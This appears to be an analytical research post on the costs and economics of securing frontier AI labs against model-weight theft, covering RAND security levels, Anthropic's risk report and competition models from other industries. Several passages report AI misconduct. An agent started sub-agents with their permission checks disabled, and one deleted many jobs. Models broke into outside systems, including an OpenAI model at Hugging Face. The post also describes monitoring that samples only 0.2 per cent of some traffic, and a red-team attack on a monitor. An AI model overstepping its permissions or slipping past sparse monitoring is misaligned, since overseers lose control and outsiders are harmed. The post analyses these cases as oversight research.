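The claim looks plausible when we compare the four costs for a hypothetical lab. All the assumptions in this table are illustrative.

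| Cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Security adds 10% to the price of a $50 billion site, spread over five years | $1 billion |
| Staff | 800 people at $500,000 each | $0.4 billion |
| Computing capacity | Controls use 5% of $50 billion of yearly computing | $2.5 billion |
| Research speed | Research is 10% slower, which adds 1.2 months of delay each year at $4–7 billion a month | $5–8 billion |

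Lost speed is the largest item here, but construction would match it if security raised the price of the site by at least half, or if research slowed by only 1 or 2 per cent. The last row measures revenue, while the others measure spending. It would shrink, perhaps to about the size of the loss of capacity, if the lab could avoid some of its computing costs when sales fell.

The total is $9–12 billion a year, well below the best-known guess. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but added that he had no well-calibrated estimate. Ladish runs the research non-profit Palisade Research and worked on Anthropic's security team in 2022, when it had two part-time people.

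A third of Anthropic's operating costs at their third-quarter rate would be about $23 billion a year. Ladish's guess may have been right for the much smaller companies of early 2024 but too high for today's. A lab designs a secure enclave only once, however many machines it installs, so security should take a smaller share of the budget as the lab grows. Other costs, such as lost computing capacity, grow with the lab, and if those are large, his guess might be closer.

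The effect on a lab's lead also depends on whether it loses time once or continually. A six-week delay to move into a secure site happens once, but if the rules inside then make research 10 per cent slower, the lab falls another 1.2 months behind each year. After two and a half years, the slowdown alone would put it three months behind. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab could lose its lead this way even if hardly anyone noticed the slowdown from week to week.

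Slowing researchers down doesn't necessarily slow progress by the same amount, because AI research also depends on computing power. AI Lab Watch suggests that making a lab's employees ten times faster would speed up its overall progress only about threefold. If the same relationship held for small changes, making researchers 10 per cent slower would slow progress by about 5 per cent, which would halve the last row of the table. By the same reasoning, losing computing capacity would slow research as well as waste money.

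Delays may also set labs back further as AI development speeds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay would have the year before.

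### Automation and early design

Labs can avoid some of this lost time. Nevo argues that developing the tools and facilities for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because labs can keep working as usual until they need them. AI Lab Watch makes a similar case for starting early. Compressing the preparations into much less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so a lab that waits until the danger is obvious may have to stop work or continue without protection.

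A lab that prepares early might pay for a secure site that it never needs. For a $50 billion site with a 10 per cent security premium, the unused protection would cost $5 billion, about as much as one month's delay in the earlier example. A lab that expects to need SL5 at all could reasonably treat the premium as insurance against a longer stoppage later.

AI can also do some of the security work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Claude is helping to write replacements for software from outside suppliers, according to Mathur. This could make it less expensive to reduce dependence on outside code, one of the larger software problems at SL4. AI might also shorten the wait for approval of new code, although someone would have to check that the reviewing model was trustworthy.

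AI Lab Watch therefore suggests that labs begin with the work AI won't speed up much, and with whatever makes later automation possible. This seems sensible, because a better model won't make background checks much faster, and chips will still have to be manufactured. Software work is easier to postpone, as long as labs promptly fix flaws that attackers could use now.

These measures do more to shorten the preparations for SL5 than to remove its daily restrictions. Automation might also ease those restrictions if AI systems do most of the research, because they can work behind an air gap and don't need to travel or meet colleagues. But they would still need approved code and outside data, and a lab would have to contain them as well as protect them.

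A lab could measure much of this before committing to SL5. It could have one research team work under SL5 rules for a few months while a similar team carried on as usual, then compare how many experiments each completed and how long they took. The comparison would be imperfect because the teams would have different projects, but it would replace the invented 10 per cent in the table with a measured figure.

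## How secure are the leading labs now?

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), according to security assessments that the *Financial Times* described on 4 December 2026. If that is right, both could probably keep out criminal gangs but not a capable intelligence service. The *Financial Times* notes that the rating is a judgement of how well the defences would hold, and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model.

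The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Press accounts of the story don't name the assessors or describe their evidence, and Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify it. The rating might be based on attempts to break in, or only on a comparison of the companies' policies with RAND's list.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, supports this assessment on the record. She is quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen is research director at IAPS, so she probably knows the subject well, but she doesn't specify in the quoted remarks which measures are missing, and a lab "just below" SL3 could lack one of its 262 controls or a hundred.

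The story appeared in the same week as a National Security Agency warning about encryption. According to Gupta, US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some encryption standards. An adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. US officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. RAND's levels describe how well a lab protects its weights. A mathematical method for breaking a code is more like a research idea, which is easier to steal, so a lab that protects its weights at SL3 could protect such a method much less well.

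Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments would have to keep cooperating. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". These positions are compatible, since a company can spend heavily on security and still be unable to stop a state.

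The labs seem to have improved. In May 2024 RAND listed priority measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and running insider-threat programmes. It said none was widely in place, though labs could introduce them all within a year. Thiergart's remark a year later about copies on laptops implies that some labs were still below SL2. If OpenAI and Anthropic are now close to SL3, they have probably gained about a level since then, though Thiergart may have had other labs in mind.

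### What Anthropic conceded in August

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, summarises the appendix on weight security in a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. Anthropic designed its defences to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several unknown software flaws. The company acknowledges this weakness and says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

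That last claim is plausible, and it agrees with the December assessments on OpenAI. But Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, and it benefits if readers believe that everyone has the same problem.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from outside providers, some less secure than others. Better models strengthen attackers faster than defenders can improve. When a lab blocks distillation and checks its customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

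The most valuable target may be a model that no customer has used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model, Model 2, which the company describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available to outside customers at the time. Keeping Model 2 inside the company makes distillation much harder but doesn't protect the weights from theft. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi argues that such a theft would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for leaving state attackers out of scope.

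The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and lists of approved software. Privileged cloud users have to log in again every hour. Anthropic described several of these measures in May 2025, when it introduced this set of protections, so the list is little help in judging how much the protections have improved since then.

How Anthropic configures its security controls matters as much as which controls it lists. Its limit on outgoing data could delay a thief by decades or by only a few weeks, depending on the figure it chose. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed those caveats from the public version, so readers can't tell which six they apply to.

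### Failures in daily use

The incidents in the August report give outsiders more evidence about lab security. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

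Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't reach the weights or any customer data, so the incident doesn't show that the weights were easy to steal. But it came through a supplier, the kind of weakness SL3's supplier rules are meant to prevent, and Anthropic noticed only after a tip.

In another failure, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no records to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the incident, but its monitoring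 still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Where Anthropic monitors its models, it often checks only a sample. One monitor examines 25 per cent of the potentially harmful actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. If an agent made 100 calls in the second category and the monitor sampled each call independently, the monitor would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of them. If it sampled whole tasks instead, the chance would be 0.2 per cent. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

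These are mostly failures of containment and access control, which the SL3 rating for weights may not reflect. They still suggest that Anthropic has trouble applying its rules everywhere, which RAND considers the hard part even at SL2. OpenAI had similar trouble in its incidents. Anthropic may look worse partly because it disclosed so much.

### What the safety frameworks aim for

A safety framework sets out the protection a company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the company no longer promises to meet the stricter industry standard if its rivals don't.

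| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
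| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and also covers misuse by customers, so it isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3. Rosen's remark suggests that a company can have ASL-3 protections and still fall short of SL3.

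Anthropic's recommendation for the most advanced models is also less demanding than the SL5 Task Force's, though both concern a lab whose models do much of its research. Anthropic wants the weights to be safe from groups that "top-tier states" support, but asks for roughly SL4. Those states would probably make such a lab a top-priority target, and only SL5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

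In its public roadmap, as of May 2026, Anthropic aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thought it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expected to have met most of its safety goals by then, but it could still finish the security improvements after it has built the models that make them necessary.

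In the same update, Anthropic said that after initial discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The SL5 design depends on such a network. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. The delay seems reasonable for a company that may not have reached SL3, although it leaves less time to prepare for SL5. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

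OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index found that the five companies' frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute advises Meta to set up audits of its framework. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

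These weaknesses would affect security if, for example, a security team wanted to stop a launch. They don't show which RAND level any company is aiming for. The December assessments covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are more or less secure.

### What the AI Safety Index can measure

The Index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

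None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it can't assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose how much they spend. The closest indicators belong to three broader areas. "Safety frameworks" includes a company's plans for containment and other safeguards, "risk assessment" includes rewards for people who find flaws, and "existential safety" includes monitoring and control of models inside the company.

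| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |

Each grade covers a whole area, so a lab with a good grade could still have poor security, or the reverse. Anthropic's B- for its framework is the highest grade in the table, but the framework leaves the most capable attackers out of scope. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the August risk report.

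A low grade may partly reflect how little a company disclosed. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, and the institute acknowledges difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

### Why outsiders can't verify a level

A detailed description of a lab's defences would help people trying to get past them. Anthropic gives this as one reason for removing parts of its roadmap, and shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees. The August report also omits several simple ways to disable the company's monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a strong defence or an embarrassing gap.

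Outsiders with confidential access can learn more about a lab's security than the public can. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public knows that the test happened and roughly how it went, but not how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of the risk reports. The trust didn't request one for the August report, and Zvi thinks it should next time.

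A private audit would also need an agreed test, which RAND's 2024 benchmarks don't provide. The phrase "at or just below" might even describe a disagreement between two competent assessors about the same lab.

The companies may not know how secure they are. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology were off for about 50,000 outside workers, who exchanged some 133 million messages with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse, but it had already published a more favourable risk rating before it knew about the gap.

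In a similar example from Zvi, Anthropic didn't notice that models in its tests had unintended internet access until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. An honest company could also fail to notice unauthorised access to its weights, and a spy would try to leave no trace. Auditors would therefore have to test the defences directly rather than rely on the company's records, which may be missing for the systems that failed.

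## What do economics and other industries predict about competition and security?

If auditors struggle to tell how secure a lab is, its customers have even less chance. This is one step in a common argument that competition leads AI companies to underspend on security and containment. The whole argument goes like this:

1. Much of the harm from a stolen or escaped model falls on people outside the lab.
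2. Protection takes money, staff and time that the lab could use to improve its models.
3. Better models win customers, so a lab that loses time loses sales.
4. Customers can't see how secure a lab is, so they won't pay a careful lab more.

If all four are true, each lab will spend less on security than would be best for everyone, even if its managers fully understand the risks.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, gives an example from the NotPetya attack of 2017. The attackers exploited a flaw in M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 90 per cent of Ukrainian firms used, and shut those firms down. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against the company behind M.E.Doc. A lab would be in a similar position if thieves used its model to attack a hospital.

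Harm to outsiders would cause underspending on security even if there were only one lab, because a monopolist has no more reason to count other people's losses than a company with ten rivals does. Competition affects spending only through the other three steps, which hold more in some cases than in others.

Using hardware login keys and installing software updates promptly hardly slow research, while an air gap could affect every working day. Competition should therefore weaken the expensive protections at SL4 and SL5 more than it weakens ordinary good practice.

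A delay hurts a lab mostly when its rivals aren't delayed too. If every frontier lab lost six weeks to security work, they would all earn some revenue later, but none would fall behind. A lab that does the work alone risks falling behind, so its managers could want strong security for the whole industry and still not want to go first.

Marti found that US hospitals didn't seem to choose their patient-record software for its security. They followed their purchasing groups or bought whatever was popular locally. After a breach, they added security products but didn't switch record-software suppliers. If AI customers behave the same way, a careful lab will have higher costs than its rivals without attracting more customers.

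### Why a lab might protect itself anyway

A frontier lab's most valuable asset may be its lead. A rival that obtained the lab's model weights could avoid the cost of training and soon offer a similar model. Companies in other industries know this risk well, and *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (2020) lists blueprints and chemical formulas among the secrets that hackers have taken. When labs are only months apart, the leader could lose its place after a theft, so competition makes security more valuable as well as more costly.

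Some thieves would not be commercial rivals, though. A gang that used a stolen model for fraud would take few customers from the lab, and a foreign intelligence service might use one secretly without selling access.

Large customers, such as banks and government departments, can also require certificates, send their own auditors and write penalties into contracts. But they mainly want their own data kept private and the service kept running, and a lab could provide both while a dishonest engineer could still copy the weights. Some of the work needed to meet these demands also protects the weights, so demanding customers may well push labs towards SL2, but they have little reason to pay for SL5.

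A breach can damage a lab's reputation, and competition may increase the damage. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) compared US hospitals that had data breaches with similar hospitals that hadn't. It found no short-term effect on patient visits, but over three years, repeated breaches reduced visits and admissions in competitive markets. They had no significant effect where patients had little choice of hospital.

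*Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64 per cent increase in a hospital's yearly advertising spending. This suggests that hospitals care about their reputation, but also that a company can respond to a breach by spending on its image instead of its security.

A breach can hurt a lab's reputation only if people hear about it. By August 2011, 46 US states required hospitals to tell the people affected by a breach. Patients also care about their own medical records, while nobody has such a personal stake in a lab's weights.

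### Guarding weights and protecting outsiders

All these motives are stronger for guarding weights than for preventing harm to third parties. A lab loses part of its lead when someone steals its model, but keeps its weights, customers and lead when its model breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The lab may then face embarrassment, legal claims and perhaps a pause in its work, while the victim has to investigate and repair the damage and may not be compensated.

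Courts can make the lab pay for some of the damage, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its owners would bear only part of a very large loss.

A lab that cared only about its lead would still have a reason to install measures that protect both that lead and people outside the lab, such as a cap on outgoing data. It would have much less reason to limit which outside systems a model can reach, because that mostly protects outsiders.

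Even for weights, a lab's motive to protect them weakens as the model ages. If rivals catch up within months, last year's weights are worth little to the lab commercially, but they might still help someone write malicious software. A lab that guards its newest model carefully may therefore have little reason to protect old copies.

### How much would a profit-seeking lab spend?

The best-known model of this decision comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They published it in 2002, and it has a firm compare the cost of security with the losses it expects to avoid. One version uses this formula for the probability of a breach:

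probability of a breach = v / (az + 1)

Here z is spending on security in millions of dollars, v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing, and a measures how well the spending works. If a breach would cost the firm L million dollars, its total expected cost is

z + vL / (az + 1)

The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. It should stop when the saving is exactly a dollar, which happens at

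z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

Suppose a lab has v = 0.5 and a = 0.01, and would lose $10 billion if someone stole its weights. All the inputs in this example are invented. Then avL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the lab should spend about $607 million, which reduces the probability of theft from 50 to about 7 per cent. The first $100 million halves the risk, the second halving costs another $200 million, and the third would cost another $400 million, so the lab stops before completing the third.

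If the theft would also do $30 billion of damage to outsiders, someone who counted everyone's losses would use $40 billion in the formula.

| What the decision-maker counts | Loss from a theft | Cost of a dollar of security | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's losses | $10 billion | $1 | $607 million | 7.1% |
| The lab's and outsiders' losses | $40 billion | $1 | $1,314 million | 3.5% |
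| The lab's losses, including lost lead | $10 billion | $2 | $400 million | 10% |

In this example, even with no competition, the lab spends less than half of what would be best for everyone, a shortfall of $707 million, because it ignores outsiders. The last row adds competition by assuming that each dollar spent on security also costs the lab a dollar's worth of its lead. The spending that is best for the lab then falls by another third, or $207 million.

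When a lab loses a dollar of sales because its lead shrinks, society doesn't always lose a dollar, because some of those sales go to a rival that provides much the same service. If all of them did, the best amount of security spending would still be $1,314 million. If customers had to wait for something useful that nobody else offered, society would lose the full dollar, and the best amount would be $900 million.

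The gap can be much wider for more expensive defences. Suppose a were 0.0001, so that halving the risk cost $10 billion instead of $100 million. The first dollar would save the lab only 50 cents, so a lab that counted only its own losses would spend nothing. A lab that also counted outsiders' losses would do best to spend about $4.1 billion. Protection against the strongest states may be closer to this case than to the $100 million one. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm shouldn't necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because that information may cost too much to protect.

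Their model is also famous for the rule of thumb that a firm should spend no more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, says this limit holds for two broad classes of formula. Mathematicians later extended it to many others. The lab in the example expects to lose $5 billion if it spends nothing, so its limit would be about $1.8 billion. But some formulas can justify spending nearly the whole expected loss. And a firm that follows the rule but counts only its own losses can still spend far too little from everyone else's point of view.

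The model leaves out much that matters for AI labs. It covers a single period, although the University of Maryland's business school suggests that firms can update the inputs as they learn more (Maryland Smith, 2026). Nobody knows v or a for an attack by a major state. The formula assumes that each extra dollar helps a little, but half of a shielded building may be useless. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss like a frequent small loss with the same average, although the public may well be willing to pay extra to avoid a catastrophe.

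Attackers in the model don't react to what the firm does. De Cornière and Taylor try to correct this in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, in which larger firms attract more hackers. They find that security investment depends on how market structure interacts with firms' business models, so there is no general answer to whether competition helps.

Better security may also send attackers to a rival. Marti cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues that found some firms might even overspend on security for this reason. If three labs have equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to steal from the least secure one. The best-protected lab keeps its lead, but people outside the labs may be hardly any safer until all three improve.

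### A race to build AI first

In the Gordon–Loeb model the cost of falling behind has to be put in by hand. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the race itself. Their model is about safety precautions in general, not about security against theft, and it works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
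- The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

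The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

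The table shows the probability of a disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1. At that value, a team that takes no precautions and has the worst luck ties with a completely safe team that has the best luck.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
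| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. In cases the table doesn't cover, more teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If e is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

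Less enmity always makes the race safer. A team that could live with a rival's success has less to gain from a gamble.

More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about them has to choose a cautious average level of risk. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones know they can only win by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risk the smaller its lead over the second team. AI labs publish test scores that show roughly where each of them stands, so they are probably closer to this last case than to the one where teams know nothing. Tight secrecy might make the race less dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can also make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

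These results depend on several strong assumptions. The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real labs release new models several times a year and can recover from second place. It has no regulators and no customers who might prefer a careful lab. Precautions always slow a team down, and each added unit slows it by the same amount. If skipping precautions gained a team very little (a high µ in the model), most of the danger would disappear.

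In the model, a disaster is as bad for the careless team as for everyone else. This is too optimistic, because real labs may pass some of the harm on to others and so have less reason to prevent it.

The model fits containment better than security against theft. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, but a thief can also steal from the lab in second place. And if a lab could lose its capability to a thief, spending on security would slow the lab down but also protect its position in the race. A version of the model that included theft might therefore predict that labs would protect their weights carefully but take weak precautions against harm to others.

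### Airlines

Economists have tested similar predictions in industries where accidents or breaches leave a public record. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (roughly, profit as a share of sales) in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash couldn't explain the low profit. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

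Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was fairly imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the better safety.

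The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and there was no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can more easily pay for safety in a bad year, or because federal inspectors watch them more closely.

Rose measured the effect of profits, not of competition. If competition reduces profits, her results suggest it could make smaller airlines less safe. But she found no increase in accident risk after the US government deregulated the industry in 1978. In a separate survey, she describes the fear at the time that airlines competing on price might cut back on qualities passengers couldn't easily see.

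Accidents may be most likely when an airline is close to its profit target, rather than when it is poorest. Madsen found this pattern in a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU (Brigham Young University). For every 10 per cent that an airline's results differed from its target, in either direction, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. An airline just short of its target may be tempted to save a little on safety, while one far above or below it has less reason to. In the race model, risk is similarly highest when two AI labs are nearly level.

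### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear plants give a more direct test of competition. Around 2000, regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends shared by both groups.

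Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Hausman also cites work by Davis and Wolfram, who found that the plants' electricity generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

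Her explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is idle. A safety problem can shut a plant for a long time. Under the old rules, utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers, so they had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, examined the emergency-shutdown data used in this research and corrected what they considered errors in method and data. The estimated safety benefit became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. That leaves little evidence that competition made reactors safer, but it also doesn't support the critics' fear that it made them more dangerous.

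Other deregulated industries seem to have had a similar experience. US researchers found no evidence of widespread safety lapses in American airlines, American railways or British nuclear power, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Long-term safety in the American industries improved after deregulation, though much of the improvement may be due to new technology.

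Hausman adds two warnings that apply to AI. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so researchers have to study smaller events and hope the two rise and fall together. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without one, the owner might keep running a dangerous reactor and earning money from it.

### Hospitals and their software

The evidence from hospitals is less favourable to competition. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) counted about 200 reported data breaches in 380 US hospital markets between 2006 and 2011. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with five equal hospitals scores 2,000, one with four scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

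Each extra 100 points of market concentration was associated with about 5 per cent fewer breaches. By this estimate, a market with four equal hospitals would have about 25 per cent fewer breaches than a market with five. One possible explanation is that competing hospitals spend on things patients can see. Hospitals in competitive markets were more likely to train doctors or have links with a medical school, both of which are expensive and visible.

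The result is weaker than it sounds. If every hospital had the same number of breaches, a market with four hospitals would have 20 per cent fewer breaches than one with five, even if none of the hospitals were more careful. Gaynor and colleagues allowed for the number of beds, and larger hospitals did have more breaches, so the number of hospitals probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But when they looked at individual hospitals, most of the results were not statistically significant. They also compared different places instead of following the same markets as competition changed, and could only count breaches that somebody had noticed and reported.

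Marti's more recent work suggests that concentration can be harmful, but she studied concentration among the companies that sell software to hospitals. She matched breach reports with records of which software each hospital used, and found that hospitals with a vulnerable product had more breaches. A hospital was also at greater risk if it used the same supplier as other large hospitals, possibly because criminals gain more from finding a flaw they can use against many victims. She thinks antitrust policy could help.

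Both findings can be right. Competition between hospitals may draw money away from security, while a concentrated software market gives attackers one big target. The AI industry could have both problems. Fewer frontier labs would mean fewer places to steal a top model from, but more people would depend on each lab, and a successful attack on one would be worth more.

### Which industry do AI labs resemble?

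The results differ partly because a failure costs some of these companies much more than others. A nuclear plant that has to shut down loses its income at once, while a hospital that leaks patient records can still treat patients. A lab whose weights are stolen is somewhere in between, because it can keep selling its model but may soon face a new competitor. If one of its models attacks a stranger's website, the lab's losses are closer to the hospital's.

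Outside supervision matters too. Airlines and nuclear plants had inspectors with real power throughout the periods Rose and Hausman studied, so their good records don't show what competition does without inspectors. AI labs mostly lack such supervision, so hospitals are a better comparison. Gaynor and colleagues describe a policy under which US hospitals largely chose their own level of data security and faced penalties only after a breach.

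The leading labs are well funded, like the big airlines. Rose's data can't show whether large airlines were safer in bad years because they could afford to be or because inspectors watched them. If money was the reason, well-funded labs should also be able to keep up their security under pressure. If inspection was the reason, money alone won't help the labs much. Smaller labs that are short of cash resemble the smaller airlines, and they may also have models worth stealing.

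Airlines and reactor operators can also learn from failures more easily than AI labs can. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators can usually find the cause, and mechanical failures aren't timed to do the most damage. Spies look for the weakest defence, and a lab that never noticed a theft could lose part of its lead and still see no reason to spend more on security.

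## What have AI companies done when security and speed conflicted?

Airlines, reactors and hospitals offer only limited evidence of how AI labs will behave, but the labs now have a record of their own. The best evidence would be each lab's yearly security budget, compared with how close its rivals were at the time. No lab publishes its security budget, so we have to rely on individual cases in which a company chose between security and speed.

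A useful case includes a document that shows the choice, the company's reason for it, and some evidence of what the company gave up. It also has to be clear what the company was protecting, because a lab might accept a delay for security but refuse one for containment, or the reverse. Stopping spies from copying the weights is a security reason for a delay, and a model that keeps breaking into websites is a containment reason.

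The closest thing to a budget is Anthropic's estimate of its computing use for a single week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took 6 per cent of the company's AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, while research driven by AI systems took about 12 per cent. That week came before Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July, so the estimate could serve as a baseline if the company repeats the exercise. It is a poor measure of security spending, because guards, background checks and software updates need hardly any computing power.

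### Promises that depend on rivals

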